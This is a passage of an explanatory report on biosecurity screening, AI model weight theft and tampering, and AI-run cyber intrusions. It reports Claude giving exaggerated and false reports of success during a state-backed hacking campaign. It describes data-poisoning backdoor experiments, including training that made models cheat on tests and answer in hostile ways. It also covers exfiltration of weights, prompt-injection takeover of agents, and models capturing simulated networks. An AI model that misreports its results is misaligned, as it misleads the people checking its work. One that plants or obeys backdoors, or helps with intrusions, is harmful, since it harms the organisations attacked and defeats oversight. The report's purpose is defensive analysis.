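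There is less evidence of real attacks on biological production. In November 2021 BIO-ISAC, an American group through which biotechnology companies share security warnings, reported malware that it called Tardigrade at two manufacturing sites. It said the malware was unusually sophisticated and could alter its own code and act without instructions. Other security researchers who examined the sample thought it was a version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing networks that criminals often misuse. BIO-ISAC did not report that anyone had altered a product. The NotPetya attack is much better documented. NotPetya was not designed to attack biology, but Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from a US government stockpile after the attack.

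Screening orders against known threats also becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its dangerous function, according to The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or in the screening industry, tested this in a study published in Science in October 2025. They used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the DNA sequences encoding them through four screening programs. One program missed more than three-quarters of the sequences.

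The team told the software's makers and worked with them on a fix before publishing. After the fix, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work. The 3% they missed may not all be working weapons, because the team made none of the proteins and a good computer score does not prove that a protein functions. Even one that works can't copy itself. The study is good evidence that screening needs constant updating, and that suppliers can update it quickly when told about a gap.

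AI has designed things that copy themselves. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The team started from a small, very well-studied virus and needed expert laboratory work to find out which designs worked.

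### Three new cases from every case

Most laboratory products don't spread, so if an intruder spoils a batch of medicine, the batch can hurt only the people who take it. But an infectious organism multiplies, like the self-copying product in the first section.

Suppose each infected person infects three others. If nothing intervenes, one case leads to 3 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 59,049 (3¹⁰) in the tenth. By then, 88,573 people have caught the disease, including the first.

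Suppose people start taking precautions after the fifth generation, when there are 243 new cases, and each case then leads to only 0.8 new ones. The outbreak ends at about 1,340 cases in all. If the same precautions start three generations later, it ends at about 36,000, or 27 times as many. Precautions that halved the spread from the beginning, to 1.5 new cases per case, would leave only about 58 cases in the tenth generation.

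Real outbreaks are much less regular, because many die out by chance and others slow down as people become immune or stay at home. Judging by the arithmetic, though, an intruder could make an outbreak much worse without making anything biological, by delaying test results for a week or two. The 2024 attack on a London hospital's laboratory provider showed that criminals can cause such delays unintentionally.

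### The dispute over laboratory skill

Sceptics have long argued that a design file is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programmes and found that much of the necessary skill was tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down. Teams with good scientists and plenty of money still failed, including a Japanese cult whose attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s killed nobody.

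In a 2025 RAND paper on AI and biological weapons, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that people overrated tacit knowledge, and that AI models could already put much of what a beginner needed into words. Results from the Virology Capabilities Test give this some support. SecureBio, an American research group, helped develop the test, which asks questions about solving practical laboratory problems. In 2025 an OpenAI model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists who could use the internet.

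Laboratory skill is harder to measure than the ability to answer questions. To measure it, the research group Active Site ran a trial with 153 beginners in the summer of 2025. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus, without making a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

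The trial is the best direct evidence in the dispute, and in mid-2025 it favoured the sceptics. But it measured beginners, and a trained biologist would not need that kind of help. The models it used are also well over a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Automated laboratories may matter more than better advice. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed 36,000 experiments on making proteins more cheaply, which Ginkgo's robots carried out. People still prepared and loaded the materials. An intruder who took over such a laboratory would get some of the skill along with the equipment. Its operators can reduce that risk by having a person approve each new kind of experiment, though they would lose some of the speed they built the laboratory for.

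Materials also limit what an intruder can do. Synthesisers need chemicals, cells need the right conditions to grow, and an automated laboratory stocks only what its customers use. An intruder who controls the laboratory's robots can't make them use materials it doesn't have.

### Noticing an outbreak and treating it

If earlier safeguards fail, somebody has to notice that people are ill with something new. Hospitals usually test for diseases they already suspect. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so it can pick up an organism nobody was looking for. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* reports that its bedside use is spreading from a handful of National Health Service trusts towards thirty, and could identify a new pathogen in the first patients. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity*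 (2026) calls the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some classes of threat.

Vaccines take longer. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine that had completed large trials came 326 days after scientists published the virus's sequence, and governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days. If each generation of cases lasts five days, the tenth arrives on day 50. Even a vaccine that met the goal would therefore come too late to prevent the early growth, so people would depend at first on isolation, masks and clean air.

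In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from the government and companies (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Spending on detection and treatment also helps against natural diseases.

### Screening without revealing the design

Companies don't like showing unpublished designs to an outside screening service, and publishing a full list of dangerous sequences would help attackers. SecureDNA, a free screening service that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt helped found, uses cryptography to keep the designs and the list secret.

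In simplified form, the supplier's computer turns a piece of the order into a number x, raises it to a secret random power r and sends xʳ to a group of key servers. The servers raise it to their own secret power k and return xʳᵏ. The supplier's computer removes r, which leaves xᵏ, and looks that up in a database holding the same kind of scrambled number for every dangerous sequence. The arithmetic makes it impractical to work backwards from the scrambled numbers to x. This keeps the order hidden from the servers and the list of dangerous sequences hidden from the supplier. Each server holds only part of k, so an intruder would have to break into several of them to get all of it.

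This protects the design from the screening service but not from someone who breaks into the supplier, which must read the sequence to make it. Suppliers may also need to keep records. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for this requirement so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the first check, and says that many of the largest suppliers already keep such records voluntarily. An archive of customers' designs is worth stealing, so the supplier should encrypt it and keep the key elsewhere.

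Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept called SynthID Bio that watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could use the watermark to tell where a design came from, but a missing watermark would prove little, since only cooperating toolmakers will add one.

### Signed orders and customer checks

A digital signature would detect much of the tampering that Puzis and colleagues described. The researcher signs the order with a secret key kept on a separate device. If malicious software later changes a single letter, the signature no longer matches and the supplier rejects the order.

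The signature doesn't help if the software changes the order before the researcher signs it. Nobody can proofread thousands of letters on a small screen, so a second computer that the intruder hasn't reached should calculate a short fingerprint of the original design for the researcher to compare with the order's. The laboratory can also sequence the DNA when it arrives. These checks take time and would be excessive for routine orders of harmless DNA.

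Customer checks are meant to catch people who order openly for a bad purpose, so an intruder who uses a respected scientist's account will pass a check of name and employer. A supplier that receives an unusual order should contact the customer outside the account, for example by calling a telephone number it already had. This will cause some delay for legitimate researchers with unusual projects.

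### Benchtop machines and laboratory networks

No supplier's staff review each job on a benchtop synthesiser. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) listed cybersecurity among manufacturers' duties under the American rules of the time. The Center's more detailed guidance added checks on buyers and ways to track machines that change hands. It also advised manufacturers to sell reagents, the chemicals a machine consumes, only to legitimate customers if the reagents work only in their own machines. Such a reagent limits an intruder in the same way as the artificial "vitamin" in the Foresight guidelines.

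The synthesiser can also reject any job that a screening service has not approved. An intruder could steal the signing key, as with Drexler's limited assemblers, but the theft would do less damage here because a synthesiser can't make another synthesiser. Designers also have to choose between a machine that gets approval online, which exposes it to intruders, and one that works offline, which may use an outdated list of threats.

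The rest of the laboratory needs protecting too. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that a remote intruder could take over several models of DNA sequencer and alter their settings or data. Laboratories often leave old software on instruments because updating it may mean retesting the whole process. They can put the instruments on a separate network and keep clean copies of important designs offline. Designs can still be stolen from an isolated instrument. In 2019 researchers in California worked out much of a DNA sequence from the sounds a synthesiser made.

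American biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own. In September 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would still direct CISA to strengthen the industry's defences, according to *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber* (Starks, 2026).

### The rules in late 2026

For years screening was voluntary. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening method, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that each company bears the cost of screening while everyone benefits, which weakens the incentive to pay for it.

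| Place | What binds in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conditions on federal research money, with full effect from October 2027 | Privately funded buyers |
| Britain | A 2001 law on listed pathogens and toxins | No general duty to screen orders |
| European Union | National rules, where they exist | No common screening duty yet |

The United States made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal life-sciences funding in 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that a presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026.

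Under the new US screening policy, anyone receiving federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

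NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. A common standard should improve the weakest screening. But if every supplier relies on one list, a mistake in it or an intruder's change to it would affect them all, so independent checks would still be useful.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Their makers may offer to replace them or buy them back but don't have to. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, because people can alter organisms without synthetic DNA.

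Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. Bills in both houses had bipartisan support, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The funder Sentinel Bio has a less demanding target, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will pass realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers are weak, so the test results will need protecting from intruders.

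The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who supplies or uses such material in the country, but it is voluntary, as the minister Patrick Vallance confirmed in a February 2026 answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). Users must comply with the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 only when they handle synthetic material related to the pathogens and toxins it lists, according to a survey by the British government and RAND Europe. By August 2026 the government was considering a law that might require laboratories to screen customers and orders, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

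The European Commission has proposed an EU-wide Biotech Act, which had not become law by August 2026. The text from the Council of the EU describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers.

American rules may affect some European suppliers sooner. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt US standards to keep selling in the US. This gives them a reason to screen orders from federally funded American laboratories, but no legal duty to screen other orders.

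## 2022–2026: AI models as things to steal or tamper with

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few companies have spent huge sums training AI models, each of which is a set of files that an intruder could copy. A thief would need only suitable computers to use a stolen model, whereas a stolen DNA design is of little use without a laboratory.

Running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write. A thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, for what it cost to train GPT-4.

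### Why stolen weights are worse than most stolen data

After most data thefts, the owner can limit the damage, for example by canceling card numbers or changing passwords. A company whose model weights are stolen can't disable the thief's copy, and it may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks apparently came from people who had permission to use the weights, so neither required an intrusion.

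The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. AI companies ban accounts that seek dangerous help, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block some requests and answers. Neither safeguard is in the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report of that name, Anthropic's Fable 5, which is open to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. The main difference is that Fable 5 has more classifiers, so anyone who stole its weights would also have Mythos 5. Companies also train models to refuse some requests. That training is in the weights, but a thief can weaken it with a little more training.

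Of the three factors in the first section, model theft mainly affects the time until repair, which becomes unlimited because the theft can't be undone. The harm is still limited by how many chips the thief has and by the model's age, since other models will overtake it.

### How long the weights take to leave

Weights are large, so copying them out can take long enough for defenders to catch the thief. A terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) a second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte (a million bytes) a second, a terabyte takes 11.6 days and five terabytes take 58. Anthropic, which uses limits of this kind, described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report.

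The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer. The table shows the thief's chance of finishing, using two invented figures for the defenders' chance of noticing it on any given day.

| Transfer | 20% chance a day of noticing | 2% chance a day of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, no cap (2.2 hours) | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 terabyte, capped (11.6 days) | 8% | 79% |
| 5 terabytes, capped (58 days) | about 1 in 400,000 | 31% |

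With poor monitoring, a thief taking one terabyte would still succeed about four times in five. But defenders who interrupt a transfer partway have probably saved the model, because weights with a large part missing are unlikely to work, whereas a thief could still sell half of a customer list.

A cap on outgoing data is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. One megabyte a second can carry about 250,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for 5,000 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs far more capacity, spread over many data centres, and must control the total leaving every site that holds a copy of the weights. Pictures and video need much more bandwidth than text. A strict cap also slows the work of researchers, who have good reasons to move large files.

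### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of access |
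| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still being worked out in 2026 |

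The levels are a rough guide to the odds. A state can try more than once, and if each attempt had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded. The experts also agreed less about what states can do than about what criminals can do. Work on the top level has only recently produced a standard companies could follow. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

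### What the companies say about their security

In May 2025 Anthropic described a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, that included limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. In a February 2026 report, it listed ten such controls and said they were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. In August the company added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report, without identifying the six.

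Critics have questioned whether Anthropic is protected even against the attackers its security commitments cover. It had promised protection against corporate spies, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this must include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run its models. Someone at Anthropic replied that their impression was that the company was well protected against partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, though they didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

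Other developers have published less about the security they have achieved. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds weight security in 11 of the company policies it compares, but a policy can set a target that no one has met. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels as targets, recommending level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its own standard. xAI wrote in 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing.

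In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but the doubt matters mainly when judging the risk from criminals and insiders. Anthropic's own account of the risk from capable states is much the same as the reviewers'.

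Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and should be required to. They have started to hire people from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Besides the cost of salaries, Level 4 would require isolated storage, which would hinder the people who work with the weights every day. Security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

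Anthropic also expects model theft to become more tempting. As companies check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to imitate, people who want an unrestricted model have fewer other ways to get one. Customer checks are still worth having, since far more people can open an account than can steal a model's weights, but security around the weights has to improve too.

### Known intrusions

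In the incidents that have become public, intruders did not get the model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In September 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

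In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them about two weeks of access to models outside their work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same incident, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release.

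If the contractors had copied the weights, no one could have contained the incident. It is somewhat reassuring that they didn't, but the lack of a publicly known theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they know of.

### Tampering with a model

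An intruder might prefer to alter a model rather than steal it. RAND's security levels are not designed for this, since its study covered only theft and copying. A cap on outgoing traffic doesn't help either, because the intruder needs to send out almost no data.

The usual worry about tampering is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name or phrase. An intruder can try to create one by altering the weights directly or by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that link the trigger to the behaviour. Poisoning doesn't always require an intrusion, since companies train models partly on public web pages that anyone can write. Research from 2025 found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the researchers used. That backdoor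 only made the models produce gibberish.

A backdoor in a popular model would be a shared flaw on a very large scale, and ordinary testing could easily miss it. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day and one in a million contains the trigger. The backdoor would activate a thousand times a day, but a company that tried 100,000 typical requests would have a 90% chance of never triggering it.

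Companies can also inspect the training data, but checking each batch separately may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with almost no effect on its own could create a backdoor once they added clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when they mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

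Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. A likelier explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the number task always appear together, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

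L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger does, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The number q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

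In another experiment, closer to a real danger, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under an instruction that made passing the test the only goal. After training on those examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples were only a fifth of the data, mixed with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a company that tested the model only in normal use would have seen nothing wrong.

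These experiments used small language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. The researchers made or selected the poisoned data themselves and added it during fine-tuning, a late stage of training. They didn't test the first stage, in which a model learns from most of its data. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor, even when the training data included 100,000 clean ones. The experiments are good evidence that a batch of data can look harmless alone and become harmful in a mixture, but they don't show that an intruder could do this to a leading model.

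A company can test new data by mixing it with similar clean data, which means paying for extra training runs. It can also remove names, tags and templates that mark where data came from, although Clarke and colleagues haven't tested whether this works. To protect finished weights, it can keep a digital fingerprint of the approved files and check the files in use against it. This would reveal later changes, but it would miss data poisoning that happened before training, because the fingerprint would have been taken from the poisoned model.

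Tampering is easier to undo than theft if the company runs the model on its own computers. The company can replace the model with an earlier version for every user at once, if it knows when the tampering began. It would also have to check any models trained on the altered model's output, because the German experiment shows that a trait can pass between copies of the same model through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Customers who have downloaded the weights would have to replace their own copies.

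### Stolen computing power

Some intruders want the chips more than the model. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described criminals using stolen cloud passwords to run AI models at the account holders' expense, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The bill usually reveals the theft, and the account holder can end it by cancelling the password. Someone who had also stolen a model's weights could run them on hijacked chips without buying hardware. But leading models need many powerful chips working together, and these are harder to use unnoticed than a few office computers.

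In its August report, Anthropic argues that if attackers could reliably take control of AI agents by hiding instructions in what they read, thieves would already be doing so on a large scale to get free AI for ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no large operation like that, which it found somewhat reassuring. The lack of such operations is reasonable evidence that the method was hard to use at scale in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about whether a state could take control of one particular agent, since a state doesn't need the method to be cheap.

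### What theft adds when similar models are free

Anyone can legally download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. On a combined measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 tests, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

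On these figures, a thief who stole a newly released model would gain an advantage of about four to ten months. If it took two months to extract the weights and get them running, much of that advantage could be gone.

Open models can already do some of the things that make theft worrying. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, some researchers thought smaller open models might already be able to do much of what it could, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* later tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks and found them less capable than Anthropic's best models, but often capable enough to cause concern.

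So stealing an ordinary public model probably adds little to what a capable attacker can do. Stealing a model that a company has held back could add more, because the measured gap starts from the closed models people can use and leaves out stronger ones that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could secure important software, and a theft during those months would have taken away the defenders' head start. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI begins to speed up its own development.

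Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish their weights, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This kind of copying trains one model on another's answers and doesn't require stolen weights. If the accusation is right and companies find ways to prevent such copying, open models may fall further behind closed ones, which would make stolen weights more valuable.

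### Who controls the only copy

Tight security can also concentrate power. If the best model exists only on one company's isolated computers, where a few dozen people can use it without limits, outsiders may not know what it can do or what its owners are using it for. Small developers and university researchers couldn't afford level 5 security, so a rule requiring it might leave a handful of large companies or governments in charge. Peterson and colleagues wanted many AI systems that could keep one another in check, so they would have reason to dislike that outcome.

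Theft is a poor way to spread power, however. Stolen weights go to the most skilled thieves, most likely a state or a criminal group, with no reason to share them. A company that wants to spread power can publish its weights or give several independent organisations access to the same model, though those organisations would still need protection from intruders.

Good security can also restrain a company's own leaders. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought warned that a small group could use AI to seize power, partly by building secret loyalties into models. They recommended stronger security as one defence. Anthropic's current policy recommends that the industry protect model weights at RAND's level 4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy.

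Requiring a second person's approval works against a chief executive who tries to copy or alter a model secretly. It doesn't work if the whole leadership agrees to misuse a model it is entitled to run. Preventing that would take outside auditors who can see records of how the company uses its most capable models, but each auditor is one more person for an intruder to impersonate or bribe.

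## 2025–2026: AI systems that carry out intrusions

In 2017, governments that wanted to break into computers stockpiled zero-days. Peterson and colleagues predicted that somebody would eventually build attack software that could find and exploit new vulnerabilities while in contact with its target. They thought the computer systems then in use would not survive such attacks, and that the attacks would probably come before anyone built an AGI.

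They saw one advantage in attack software that could search everything. Small software makers could neglect security because intruders went after bigger ones. Without that protection, insecure products would fail early, before many people relied on them. But the attacks might also wreck so much of the world's software that the economy suffered badly before anyone could rebuild.

By December 2026 AI systems could do roughly what the forecast described. Existing computer systems had survived, although intrusions had become much more frequent.

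### A campaign with few people in it

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

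Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including finding vulnerabilities in live targets and writing exploits for them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could supervise two dozen or more intrusions at once. Peterson and colleagues had suggested that insecure computers survive partly because skilled attackers' attention is scarce, and this campaign used very little of it.

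Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the flaws was a zero-day, and security testers already use most of the tools. Claude also gave exaggerated and sometimes false reports of success, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the accounts.

Within a year, criminals and lone individuals were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. At an energy company, the intruders said they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes, though Anthropic doesn't report that they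 did so.

These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so they aren't typical of misuse. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems, no longer for their technical skill.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave defenders early access to the model under the name Project Glasswing.

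By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the alarm had been excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills an intruder needs.

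Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning a known flaw into an exploit. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured this skill, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Some doubters had compared an earlier, weaker version of the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

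In general, though, Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. This saves time for defenders, who have to check every report, and for attackers, who would otherwise pursue more flaws they can't use.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Capturing it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

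Another simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave its partners succeeded later in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all of theirs. The result suggests that an attacker may need less knowledge of industrial systems than Stuxnet's makers did, but it doesn't show that a model could break a real plant.

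In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models captured it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

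This test comes closest to the 2017 forecast, but several things made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were responding to alarms. A real security team would have had most of a day to notice the models. One important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test was harder than a real attack in one respect, because Zero Energy had none of the forgotten machines and old software that real networks usually contain.

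### The autumn 2026 attacks

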